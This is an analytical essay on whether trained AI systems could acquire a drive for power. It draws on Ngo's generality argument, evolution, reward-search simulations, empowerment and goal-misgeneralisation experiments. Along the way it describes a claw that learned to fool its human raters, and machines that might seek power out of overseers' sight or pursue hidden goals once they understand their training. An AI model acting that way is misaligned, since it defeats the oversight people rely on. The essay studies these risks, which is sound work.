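Ngo listed six abilities that make an agent goal-directed. Such an agent understands that it is part of the world, considers long plans, and judges them by their outcomes. It also takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future, works towards a single plan, and changes the plan when circumstances change. A machine needs a high degree of all six to seek power as a means, on a scale that threatens people. It might lack many of them and still want power for its own sake, because it wouldn't have to work out what the power would be for.

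This makes human behaviour hard to interpret. Ngo wrote that the argument that capable agents will seek power as a means to other goals seems intuitive because we all do things like earning and saving money, and can imagine doing them much better if we were cleverer. But if a man saves money because an evolved drive makes him enjoy having it, we can't infer from his savings how far ahead he reasons.

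Ngo pointed out that humans likewise didn't need to plan centuries ahead to dominate the planet. Their dominance therefore doesn't show that intelligent creatures seek to dominate when they think about their long-term interests. Many individuals each expanded their own influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further away. If every generation had settled 10 kilometres beyond its parents, people would have spread 10,000 kilometres in 1,000 generations, or about 28,000 years, without anyone planning beyond their own move.

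So the human conquest of the world is poor evidence that intelligence leads to long-range plans for power. It isn't evidence against this either, since some people clearly do make such plans. But if people took over the world by each wanting slightly more than they had, a large group of machines might do so too. Ngo thought this short-term striving might be stronger in machines that had competed with one another during training, because each would have learned to seek influence to get ahead of the rest.

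### The argument in four steps

We can now set out the generality argument:

1. The ancestral environment was open-ended. It kept presenting people with different and unfamiliar problems, so selection favoured general competence.
2. Power helped with most of these problems.
3. People who wanted power directly did better than people who had to work out its uses each time.
4. Selection therefore strengthened the desire for power.

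Ngo wrote that the need to pursue goals in an open-ended environment pushed humans to develop general intelligence, and that evolution had ingrained a drive towards power. But he didn't say that the drive arose because general competence required it.

Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that versatile creatures did better if they wanted power, not that general competence required the desire. To show that, one would have to rule out every other way of becoming versatile. The desire might also have been a by-product of something else, such as rivalry within groups, which might have favoured cleverness and a taste for dominance separately.

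If wanting power is necessary for general competence, every machine that can do what people can do will want power. If it is only useful, whether a machine wants power will depend on how people train it. If the human desire for power was a by-product of rivalry, a machine that never had rivals may not have that desire.

### How open-ended the environment was

Human ancestors faced many kinds of problems, but some much more often than others. Ngo told Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that humans are especially good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources, hunting and fighting. He said we are not specialised for mathematical research or for working out how to improve our societies, and attributed this to the environment in which we evolved.

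If that is right, humans are broadly competent but especially good at activities that bring power. One could then explain the drive for power without appealing to general competence. People who liked expanding and fighting might have had more children because those activities were advantageous, as they might be for a much less versatile animal.

Ngo drew a hopeful conclusion from this. Since machines won't have developed in our ancestors' environment, they might become better than humans at research before they become better at seeking power. He still expected sufficiently intelligent machines to surpass us at both.

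### Whether it is better to want power than to work out its uses

There is reasonable evidence that status brought men more children in many kinds of society, but this is much weaker evidence that power helped with most problems. Even if power was useful for everything, people could have sought it only as a means to other ends. The argument therefore depends most on the claim that wanting power for its own sake worked better.

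Suppose one of Ruth's distant ancestors can gain an ally by spending ten days helping a neighbour build a shelter. Let v be the number of days' work the ally will save her over the years. She should help if v is more than 10.

But she is a bounded agent, one that can't work out all the consequences of its actions. She can think of quarrels in which an ally would be useful, but not of floods or illnesses that she has never seen. If she foresees only half of the benefit, she values the ally at v/2 and helps only if v is more than 20, so she turns down every ally worth between 10 and 20 days.

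Now suppose she inherits a liking for having allies, which is worth 5 days' work to her. She will help if

v/2 + 5 > 10

which is the same as v > 10. The liking exactly makes up for her lack of foresight, even though she still has no idea what she failed to foresee.

Her sister, who foresees everything, would do worse with this liking. She would help whenever v + 5 is more than 10, so she might spend ten days gaining an ally who will save her only six. A liking for power therefore helps only someone who underestimates its uses.

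The correction is exact only for the numbers in this example. If helping an ally took four days instead of ten, the short-sighted woman would help everybody, including neighbours who would never help her back. If it took 30 days, she would help only if v were more than 50, so she would still turn down many good allies. A fixed liking works well only when the time that help takes and the typical errors stay roughly the same. Selection could adjust the strength of the liking if conditions changed slowly, but not from one neighbour to the next.

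There are other ways to make up for poor foresight. The woman could follow a general rule of keeping something in reserve, or her grandmother could tell her to make friends before she needs them. She could also come to like having allies because they had repeatedly helped her, as Mill described.

An inherited liking for allies has an advantage over a learned one when the benefits are rare. If a severe drought comes once in 40 years, a young woman may never have seen one, and so may not have learned to like the allies who would help her survive it. But over 10,000 years there would be about 250 such droughts. If families with more allies survived them more often, selection could strengthen the liking even in people who had no chance to learn it. This is probably the best argument for an inherited drive. It is weaker for people with long memories and language, because a grandmother who survived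 the last drought can explain what it was like.

General competence also weakens this step. Ngo told Filan that one can think of generality as coping with a wide range of environments, learning from very few examples, or acting coherently over long periods. A creature that was very good at these things could work out when it would need allies, so it would have little use for a liking for them. The argument works best for ancestors who were versatile enough to use power in many ways but not far-sighted enough to know when they would need it. Our ancestors may well have been like that for a very long time. If so, the drive could have helped them while they were only partly competent, without being something that full competence requires.

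Other things besides power also help with most problems, including knowledge. If selection made such things attractive in themselves, people should enjoy learning even what they can't use, and they do. The argument explains this curiosity better than it explains the desire for power, because nobody can calculate what a discovery is worth before making it, while the uses of an ally or a store of food are easier to foresee.

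### Unambitious people and versatile animals

Many excellent doctors, engineers and mathematicians don't want to be in charge of anything, which wouldn't be the case if general competence required a drive for power. In the experiment with pairs of strangers, many participants wouldn't pay anything to decide what the strangers received.

This is better evidence about dominance than about power in the broad sense. A mathematician who refuses to chair her department may still guard her savings and her free time. She can also be unambitious because other people run the university and protect her home. And a trait that helped a species become competent needn't be present in every competent member.

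Ngo described a different way capable people fail to seek power. When readers of *AGI safety from first principles* asked why a machine with a modest goal wouldn't gather influence to achieve it more reliably, he gave the example of someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten coffees would make it slightly more likely that at least one arrived. Most people don't consider this, because they think of the goal as getting a coffee, not as maximizing the probability of getting one. Similarly, if the only way to put a cup on a table were to bring about world peace, Ngo would give up on the cup. He thought some people are like this about all their goals, and saw no reason why a machine couldn't be too.

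A reader suggested that this was a difference in how goal-directed an agent is rather than in its goals. It may be both, but either way the example shows that someone can be intelligent and have goals that power would serve, yet neither want power for itself nor seek it as a means.

In animals, versatility and competition for rank do not always go together. Zador and LeCun pointed out that female Asian elephants are intelligent but live without clear dominance hierarchies. An octopus can open a jar to get at a crab, and most octopuses live alone. Chickens have strict pecking orders but are not known for their versatility. A desire for dominance seems more closely related to how an animal lives among others of its kind than to how many problems it can solve.

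These animals make it harder to believe that general competence and a desire to rule always go together. None of them is nearly as versatile as a human, though, so someone could still argue that a drive for power becomes necessary only at our level. An octopus that defends its den might also want power in the broad sense, since it is holding on to a resource. The version of the argument that still holds is that a liking for power could have been useful to versatile ancestors with poor foresight.

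### Past rewards and future uses

On that version of the argument, whether a machine comes to like power depends on its training. Ngo wrote that an agent always rewarded in training for accumulating resources might aim to amass as many as possible. He added that agents that had competed in a small simulated world might still want to outcompete one another after people put them to work in a much larger one.

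In this argument, resources are a subgoal that the agent pursues because doing so was associated with reward in training, whether or not they will help with anything now. Instrumental convergence instead describes an agent that seeks resources because it expects them to help.

The tank machine could seek control of the electricity for either reason. Suppose its developers trained it in a simulated village where it never had access to the electricity. Training couldn't have given it a drive to control the supply, but in the real village it might still calculate that control would help keep the tank full. Suppose instead that it had controlled the supply in thousands of simulated villages, and the tank had always been fuller as a result. It might then seek control even in a village where water flows downhill into the tank and the pump makes no difference.

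The two processes can also reinforce each other. A machine that already likes control has less need to foresee how control will be useful, and a machine that plans well will find more ways to get what it likes.

### What training would have to be like

A machine could come to like power in this way only if it could get power during training. Ngo imagined an AI that receives a reward for each maths problem it solves and can only think about the problems, with no chance to seize more resources. Its training would fit either a goal of solving maths problems by any means possible or a goal of solving them by thinking, and Ngo didn't believe we could simply assume the first.

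A reader objected that nobody trained humans to launch rockets, yet they did. The objection is fair if it means that people can apply old motives in new places. Ngo thought that goals learned on a small scale could grow. Humans evolved in fairly limited surroundings, but some now spend their lives trying to influence the whole world, or care about what will happen centuries from now. So a machine might learn to seek power on a large scale just by collecting tools or territory in a game during training, if it later treated money and computers as the same kind of thing.

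Having power must also lead to reward. Some training makes this unlikely even when there are resources to collect. If the simulation ends as soon as the machine finishes its task, leftover resources are useless, and a machine that spent time building up a reserve will usually do worse. Reserves help when a long series of different problems follows and the machine can carry over what it has gathered. Such a series is the closest equivalent to the droughts and quarrels our ancestors faced.

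The argument also requires training to produce a desire for power more easily than the ability to work out what power is for. Shah's tic-tac-toe example suggests when this might happen, since a search may find simple rules long before it finds a program that looks ahead. If a machine gets access to resources while it still plans badly, training could reinforce a direct attraction to them, because nothing else would make the machine collect them. If it can already plan well, it will collect resources whenever they are useful, and a separate liking for them would add little to its reward. Whether a machine acquires a desire for power could therefore depend heavily on the order in which it learns things.

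The last condition is that developers do not reliably penalise the machine for seeking power. Foraging bands mocked, deserted or killed men who tried to rule them, yet the desire to dominate apparently survived. Developers may do better, because they can inspect far more of what a machine does and penalise it every time, but they can penalise only what they notice. Ngo mentions a simulated claw that researchers trained to grab a ball, using the approval of people who watched it on camera. It learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Similarly, penalties for visible power-seeking might teach a machine to seek power where nobody is looking.

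Dogs are an example of these conditions failing. Ngo told Filan that in a very abstract sense, selective breeding gives dogs an incentive to take over the world, presumably because a dog that ruled the world could have as many puppies as it liked. Nobody worries about this, because breeding doesn't push dogs' motives in that direction. No dog has been in a position to take over, so no breeder has had the chance to reward one for it, and people are reluctant to breed from a dog that bullies its owner. Selection can only act on behaviour that occurs, so the behaviour that would score best in theory may never appear.

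### Answering questions and competing for resources

The conditions apply very differently to different kinds of training, and Ngo's two main examples are near the extremes. One is a system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions. The other is an agent that learns by acting in a complicated simulated world, perhaps competing with other agents.

The question-answering system gains nothing in training from an answer that would bring it money or influence, since such an answer doesn't make the rest of its training easier. Ngo could imagine such systems answering questions that no human can while having none of the six abilities that make an agent goal-directed. He compared them to the human visual system, which does very useful work but isn't very goal-directed.

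He also had a more general reason to expect this. According to Moravec's paradox, the skills that seem hardest to people are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. Science seems harder to us than wanting things, but wanting things is a much older ability. It might therefore be easier to build a machine that does scientific research than one with goals and desires like ours. Understanding the world and changing it seem closely connected to us, perhaps because selection favoured ancestors who used their understanding to improve their own situation.

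An agent in a simulated world, by contrast, can collect things, and if the world is complicated enough, agents that consider the long-term effects of their actions will generally do better. Competition increases the pressure to plan, because an agent that plans more broadly and further ahead than its rivals can beat them. It also makes power more useful, since whatever one agent holds is unavailable to the others. If the generality argument applies to any machine, it should apply to such an agent.

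Even here, Ngo was cautious about predicting the result. Among humans, dealing with many other agents also led to altruism. An agent that needs partners may do badly if it always tries to dominate them, and developers could design a world in which an agent that grabs resources loses more in help from others than it gains. Competitive training gives an agent the most reason to like power for its own sake, but it also teaches planning, which may make the agent best able to do without that liking.

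Ngo doubted that developers would stop at systems that only answer questions. A system with the goal of helping people understand the world might be much more useful than one that only gives accurate answers. If several kinds of training work, companies have a reason to choose the one that produces the most capable agents. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) gives the example of combining two kinds of training in a single neural network, a system loosely modelled on the brain. The network learns to predict large amounts of data and also learns by reinforcement to carry out a wide range of tasks on a computer.

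### Which goals survive varied training

In this later work, Ngo also described more exactly how a machine could come to want power. In his terms, a system follows a heuristic if it goes straight from a situation to an action, and pursues a goal if it represents the possible outcomes of its actions and chooses between actions by how much it values those outcomes. He thought, as Shah had, that most systems of the time mostly followed heuristics. But he expected more capable ones to rely increasingly on goals, because he found it hard to imagine a system carrying out a complicated strategy in the real world without in some sense knowing what it was aiming for.

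Ngo argued that the goals a machine carries into new situations will probably be those that training reinforced in many different environments. Suppose a machine trains on 100 tasks. Wanting to win at chess helps with one of them, but wanting more resources might help with 80, so training would reinforce the desire for resources far more often. His examples of such goals were curiosity, making money and empowerment, a technical term for an agent's ability to influence what happens to it. Researchers sometimes reward curiosity or empowerment directly, but Ngo thought it plausible that machines would come to value them anyway, just because they were correlated with other rewards.

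This is very close to the generality argument, with training in place of natural selection. It supplies the link that was missing in 2020 by making the variety of tasks the reason the machine develops a drive for power.

But training on varied tasks also favours other goals. Ngo's list of goals that training would reinforce widely included obedience and honesty, which developers try to reward in every task. If obedience helps with all 100 tasks and gaining resources helps with 80, training favours obedience. The list also included goals that come from how people supervise the machine, such as giving answers that sound plausible whether or not they are true. He expected a machine to learn a mixture of these goals. At first, the goals that developers want would mostly guide its behaviour, while people noticed and penalised the exceptions. He expected this to change once the machine understood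 its own training well enough to get high reward while pursuing other goals.

Our ancestors had no trainer who rewarded obedience in every situation they met. So even if an open-ended environment gave humans a drive for power, varied training might give a machine a stronger drive to do as it is told. This depends on whether developers can recognise obedience, which may become harder as machines do things that people can't easily check.

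Ngo also suggested that goals learned early in training might remain strong later. He compared them to curiosity, sexual desire and territoriality, which evolution ingrained so deeply in our animal ancestors that they still sometimes override people's kinder motives. If he is right, a machine that acquired a liking for resources while it was bad at planning could keep that liking after it had learned to plan and no longer needed it.

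Ngo had only modest evidence in 2022. The AI company DeepMind had trained agents on many different games in a simulated world called XLand, and the agents learned to experiment, use simple tools and switch to easier targets when they could. Ngo called these behaviours heuristics, which seems right. They show that varied training can reinforce behaviour that is useful almost everywhere, but an agent may use tools in many games without wanting them. To find out whether it wants them, researchers would have to put it in a game where tools don't help and see whether it still goes out of its way to collect them.

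## Simulations in which a means becomes an end, 2005–2025

Researchers have used simulated agents to find out when it helps to value a means for its own sake, and whether training can make an agent do so when nobody intended it. A simulated agent's likings are numbers in a program, so researchers can change them and compare the results. This allows experiments similar to giving half of a population a stronger liking for allies and seeing which half has more grandchildren, which nobody can do with humans.

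### Searching for the best thing to want

In reinforcement learning, designers usually reward an agent for the result they care about. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether designers could get more of that result by rewarding something else. (This Singh is a computer scientist, not Glowacki's co-author on the Pleistocene.) They had evolution in mind, since natural selection has shaped animals' brains to reward things like eating rather than having descendants.

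They kept two measures apart. Fitness is how well the agent's life goes by the standard of the designer or of natural selection, such as how much food it eats. The reward function is an inner score that the agent has from birth and learns to increase. The optimal-reward problem is to find the reward function that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here r is a reward function, h is the history of an agent that spends its life learning to increase r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into and the chance events in its life. "Argmax" means that r* is the reward function that makes this average highest.

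Each agent learns about its environment over its lifetime, while an outer search, which stands in for natural selection, compares how well agents with different reward functions do. The candidate reward functions include fitness itself, so the winner can't do worse than an agent rewarded for exactly what the designer wants, and it may do better.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained fitness for every moment it was not hungry. Water added nothing to its fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Under the best one, a hungry agent received −0.05 for each moment it was also thirsty and −0.01 for each moment it was not. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst.

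Water was only a means to eating, so agents in this world did better by valuing a means for its own sake. But how strongly they valued it mattered a great deal. Fitness was highest when the penalty for thirst was 0.04, the difference between the two rewards above. Some other reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough.

### Boxes and food

Another experiment, described most fully in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, comes closer to play. The grid now had two boxes, each in a different corner. A closed box held food. When the agent began to open it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat then, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step, and once closed, it held food again. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness.

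The researchers ran this under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and there was food throughout. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. They tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes. These were the winners:

| Situation | Reward with food throughout | Reward with food only in the second half |
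|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, a hungry agent got a higher reward when a box was half-open than when neither was, so it had a reason to open boxes whether or not it ate. The negative numbers in the last column don't contradict this, because the agent's choices depend on how rewards compare between situations.

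In the step condition, agents with the winning reward function ran back and forth opening empty boxes for the first half of their lives. When food appeared, they had already learned where the boxes were and how to get to them. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn this. They also tended to stay near one box and wait for it to close, whereas the winning agents ate from both. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they didn't stop to eat often enough.

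The liking for opening boxes can't have been learned in the way Mill described, because opening a box never brought any food during the first 10,000 steps. It was part of the reward function from birth. Singh and colleagues think human curiosity is inborn for similar reasons. Children begin to explore soon after birth, before exploring could have brought them much, and the chance to explore doesn't have to lead to food again to stay attractive. Similar evidence about children and control would support the idea of an evolved drive for power.

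Singh and colleagues concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. They call a behaviour intrinsically motivated if it is distantly connected with reproductive success, as play is, and extrinsically motivated if it is closely connected, as eating is. By the definition used for Ruth's motives, the winning agents valued both eating and opening boxes intrinsically, because their programs rewarded each directly.

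### Likings that make up for an agent's limits

An agent can get more food when it is rewarded for something besides eating, because the agent is limited in what it can learn. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for eating would have learned the best way to behave if it had enough time in an unchanging world and a suitable learning method, but the ten thousand steps it had were too few.

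Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied other limits. In their main example, a simulated bird looked for worms on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor.

In one version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst starting point, it had to plan eight steps ahead to find a path to the worm. When the worm was far away, no direction looked better than another to a bird that planned only four steps ahead, so it wandered at random. Sorg and colleagues gave this bird an extra reward for actions it hadn't taken recently from the same place. It then searched the corridors systematically until it was close enough to a worm to plan a path to it.

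They repeated this for every planning depth from zero to nine. The extra reward didn't help a bird that couldn't plan, because it acted at random whatever its rewards, or one that could plan eight steps ahead, because it already behaved perfectly. At depths in between, the extra reward helped greatly, sometimes at least as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other limits and environments, with the largest benefit at an intermediate level of ability.

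In another version, the bird could plan any distance ahead, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's location, and it didn't remember which corridors it had already checked. A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, and a bird with it ate about 409. In longer runs, this bird caught about 65 per cent as many worms as one that could remember where it had looked.

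The bird's liking for novelty had to last its whole life, because there was always another worm to find. Designers sometimes give an agent extra rewards that speed up early learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end. Such rewards would not have helped here, because the bird could never learn to do without them.

Unlike the bird with poor foresight, which needed to be curious, an agent with a poor model of its world needed to be cautious. Sorg and colleagues built a world with a dark room in the middle, where the agent couldn't tell one end from the other. An agent rewarded only for food kept entering and leaving on the same side, though it predicted it would come out on the other. The best reward function penalised the agent for entering places where its predictions kept failing, so it took the long way round. With this penalty, the agent caught 0.0895 worms per step, compared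 with 0.0138 for the agent rewarded only for food and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoided the room.

Singh and colleagues mention a similar result from economics. An agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do better if it wanted only descendants, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also values steps along the way, such as eating and sex. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* says alternative rewards might be especially useful in varied environments, in changing environments and when agents live only a short time. Human foragers faced at least the first two of these conditions.

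These experiments therefore support the step in the generality argument that most needed support, that a creature with limited foresight can do better by wanting a means directly. They don't show that the means would be power, because the search could choose only among rewards the researchers had thought of, which were for things like novelty, thirst and half-open boxes. The experiments do more to explain curiosity than any other human motive.

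### A tool that takes a day to make

A smaller example shows how foresight affects the value of a liking. Suppose an agent lives for two days. On the first day it can gather 1 unit of food, or it can make a tool, the only one it can ever make, and get no food. On the second day it can gather 1 unit or, if it has the tool, hunt and get 5.

An agent that looks one day ahead gathers, because gathering brings 1 unit of food that day and making the tool brings none. The next day it has no tool, so it gathers again and ends up with 2 units. Suppose that making the tool carries an internal reward of b, which affects the agent's choice but isn't food. If b is more than 1, the agent makes the tool. The next day hunting brings more food than gathering, so it hunts and ends up with 5 units. An agent that looks two days ahead makes the tool without the internal reward, because it compares 1 + 1 = 2 units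 with 0 + 5 = 5.

If the animals then leave and hunting yields nothing, the short-sighted agent still makes the tool, because it likes making it. It gathers on the second day and ends up with only 1 unit. A planner who knows that the animals have gone gathers on both days and gets 2. The table also includes a planner that has the liking:

| Agent | Food if hunting yields 5 | Food if hunting yields nothing |
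|---|---|---|
| Looks one day ahead | 2 | 2 |
| Looks one day ahead and likes making the tool | 5 | 1 |
| Informed, looks two days ahead | 5 | 2 |
| Informed, looks two days ahead and likes making the tool | 5 | 1 |

A planner gains nothing from a preference for making the tool when hunting works. When hunting fails, the preference leads it to give up a unit of food for a tool it knows is useless, because it values the tool more than the food.

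Whether selection favours the liking depends on how often hunting works. Let p be the share of places where it does. Short-sighted agents with the liking then get, on average,

5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

which is more than 2 whenever p is more than 1/4. The liking can therefore spread among short-sighted agents even if the tool is useless in most places. Informed planners without it average

5p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 3p

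which is higher by 1 − p. If hunting works in nine places out of ten, planning is worth only a tenth of a unit more than the liking. A brain that can plan two days ahead probably needs more food than that, so selection might settle for the liking.

As with the ancestor deciding whether to help a neighbour, a liking works best when it equals the benefit the agent fails to foresee. The tool brings 4 extra units on the second day, so if the food available on the first day varies, the best b is 4 for an agent that foresees none of this benefit, 2 for one that foresees half and 0 for one that foresees all of it.

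Better foresight should therefore weaken a drive, if selection has time to act. If foresight improves faster than selection can act, perhaps because people learn to write and keep accounts, they will keep a drive that was the right strength for their less far-sighted ancestors but is too strong for them.

The example also shows why a trained machine might keep a liking that it acquired before it could plan, as Ngo suggested. Where hunting always works, a planner gets 5 units with or without the liking, so training that scores only the food does not tend to remove it.

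### Rewarding control directly

Power, unlike a hunting tool, helps with many things, so researchers who want to simulate a liking for it need a measure of power that a program can calculate. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more places it can reach, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities, and they wanted a single quantity that would cover all of these.

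An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry about what it later observes. Imagine that the agent is trying to send a message to itself, writing with its actions and reading with its senses a few steps later. The more different messages could get through, the more control it has. In symbols,

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent observes after them. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits that the observation reveals on average about which actions the agent took. This depends on how often the agent uses each sequence, p(a), so the formula takes the frequencies that give the highest value.

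If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. The robot that had to choose between two halls would have an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits in the hall with one room and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in the hall with three. If two of the three rooms looked identical to the robot, its empowerment in that hall would fall to 1 bit. Unlike Turner's POWER, empowerment requires no assumption about what the agent's goals might be, but it depends on what the agent can sense.

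An agent rewarded for empowerment moves to where its actions can lead to the most distinct outcomes. On a grid where it can stay put or move in four directions, a single step in the open has five possible outcomes, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, so the agent leaves the corner. It will also avoid being locked in or switched off, since it would then control nothing. Klyubin and colleagues sum up this behaviour as "keep your options open", other things being equal.

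Such an agent seeks control for its own sake, even where control has no use. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash of light and see it. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the creature gained nothing from the flash except seeing it. The agent may also avoid using its options. If the robot could wait in the hall with three rooms, it would stay there forever rather than enter a room it couldn't leave.

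Research on empowerment puts the evolutionary explanation of the drive for power in a form that a computer can work with. Klyubin and colleagues thought something like empowerment might have helped evolution. Natural selection works only through births and deaths, which is slow, especially in small populations, while an individual that sought control would get guidance at every step. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) similarly suggest that being prepared might be a good sign of future fitness, which an agent could use without waiting to see which situations turn out well.

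In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary program to shape an agent's senses on a grid where a source gave off a signal. The program scored each design by its empowerment over four steps, with a small penalty for complexity. At the source, it produced senses that gave the agent 4.32 bits of control, enough to tell 20 outcomes apart. At the most distant point tested, it produced 2.81 bits, enough for 7. These results show that selection for empowerment can adapt senses to a place. They don't show that selection for survival would favour empowerment, because the researchers chose empowerment as the fitness measure. A direct test would add empowerment to the candidate rewards in the optimal-reward problem, score the agents by survival, and check in which environments, if any, the agents rewarded for empowerment survive best.

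### Keys and chests

All these agents pursued something as an end because their programs rewarded it. Ordinary training does not reward the means, so an agent would come to pursue it as an end only by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports what it describes as the first experiments to demonstrate such accidents, including the one with the agent that collected keys and ignored chests.

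That agent was a neural network that played a video game from the picture on the screen. It moved through a maze, picking up keys and opening chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn a reward. The mazes varied, so the agent couldn't memorise a route. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with four keys and eight chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so an agent that collects every key will do well.

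Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent usually went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The main text doesn't say how often this behaviour occurred, but it did occur in repeated training runs with different random starting points.

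The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests, which made keys easier to learn from. In Ngo's terms, keys were a rewarded subgoal. The agent could find its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, which is better evidence that it valued them than a fixed routine would be. But it might just have learned to go to the nearest key and treat chests as secondary, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from valuing keys.

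Langosco and colleagues made the idea of a wrong goal more exact by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour, one that it acts as if pursuing some goal and the other that it follows some unoptimised rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent gets little reward in a new setting but its behaviour is more probable under the first explanation. In a simple grid, they calculated a probability of more than 99 per cent that an agent walking to the wrong square had a goal, and about 7 per cent for one that got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds.

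Another of their games raises doubts about whether such an agent has a single goal. The agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. One part of the agent chose its actions, and another estimated how good each situation was. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, yet when the researchers let it pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times. Its actions therefore suggest a goal of moving right, while its estimates suggest a goal of reaching the wall.

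In the same game, when the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. If a liking for resources is similar, developers might prevent it by including a few training tasks in which extra resources are useless, though they would first have to suspect that it could develop. A few exceptions may not always be enough. In a maze game where the cheese was always somewhere in the top right corner during training, the agent kept heading for that corner unless the area where the cheese might be was quite large.

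Researchers have since refined these experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a game in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple, loses 1 for each collision with a monster and can also collect shields. How much agents kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples depended on how they were trained. A shield is a little more like power than a key is, because it protects the agent from others.

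*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the difference between means and ends explicit in a version of keys and chests, with one goal that rewards only chests and another that also rewards keys. The two goals are hard to tell apart in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, because an agent that likes keys will still end up opening chests. The difference usually shows when there are 10 keys and 3 chests, because that agent will make long detours to get every key.

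*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) makes the selection more natural. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns by reinforcement during its life. Its age and energy, rather than researchers' ranking of agents by a fitness score, determine whether it reproduces or dies. This is closer to how our ancestors evolved, but the rewards in the paper's title are for food and movement, so it doesn't address power either.

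Even a clear liking for keys would be weaker evidence than a liking for power. Keys always look the same, whereas power takes different forms in different places, such as money, allies or control of a water pump. A machine that wanted power in general would have to recognise that these have something in common. The key-collecting agent didn't need to recognise anything like that, and keys gave it control only over chests. An experiment with a single task also can't test Ngo's argument that varied training favours goals that help almost everywhere.

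A better experiment would train an agent on many games in which a token buys something different each time, such as a weapon, a map or another player's help. The researchers would then give it enough experience of games where tokens buy nothing to learn this, and test it in those games. If it still made long detours for tokens, it would probably have come to value them for themselves. If it also hoarded a resource that had never appeared in training, in a game where that resource was plainly useless, it would have acquired something much more like a drive for power.

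## Whether training resembles natural selection in the relevant way: the debate from 2022

The agent that kept collecting useless keys acquired its liking for keys in training, although nobody had rewarded it for them. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether human evolution is a good guide to when training will produce such likings, and to whether a machine could acquire a liking for power in the same way. The answers depend largely on which part of human evolution and development corresponds to training.

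Many writers on AI risk compare training with evolution. Natural selection kept the genes of people who reproduced, and training keeps the changes that raise a network's score. A human drive such as hunger or ambition corresponds to a goal the network learns. If an open-ended environment gave our ancestors a drive for power, training on a wide range of tasks might give a machine one too, even if nobody intended it.

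Others compare training with the learning a person does in a lifetime. A baby is born with reward circuitry, the parts of the brain that make some experiences pleasant and others unpleasant, which shapes what she learns to want. Evolution then corresponds to the designers, who choose the machine's reward function and its method of learning. The AI researcher Quintin Pope took this view in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine about as versatile as a person), arguing that we can learn more about how a machine's values will arise from human learning and reward circuitry than from evolution.

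What the human drive for power implies about machines depends on whether training is more like evolution or more like learning within a lifetime. If Ruth was born with a liking for leading, that is worrying if training is like evolution, because the process that gave her the liking is the one we are now applying to machines. It is reassuring if training is like learning within a lifetime, because a machine would have that inborn liking only if its designers rewarded it for leading. But if Ruth learned to like leading because it kept bringing her wells and roads, the lifetime comparison becomes the worrying one, since a machine could learn the same thing without ever being rewarded for power itself.

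In the simulations, the agents that opened empty boxes started with that preference, while the key-collecting agent acquired its preference as it learned. Developers today mostly train one large network on a reward they have chosen, which is closer to the key-collecting agent's case.

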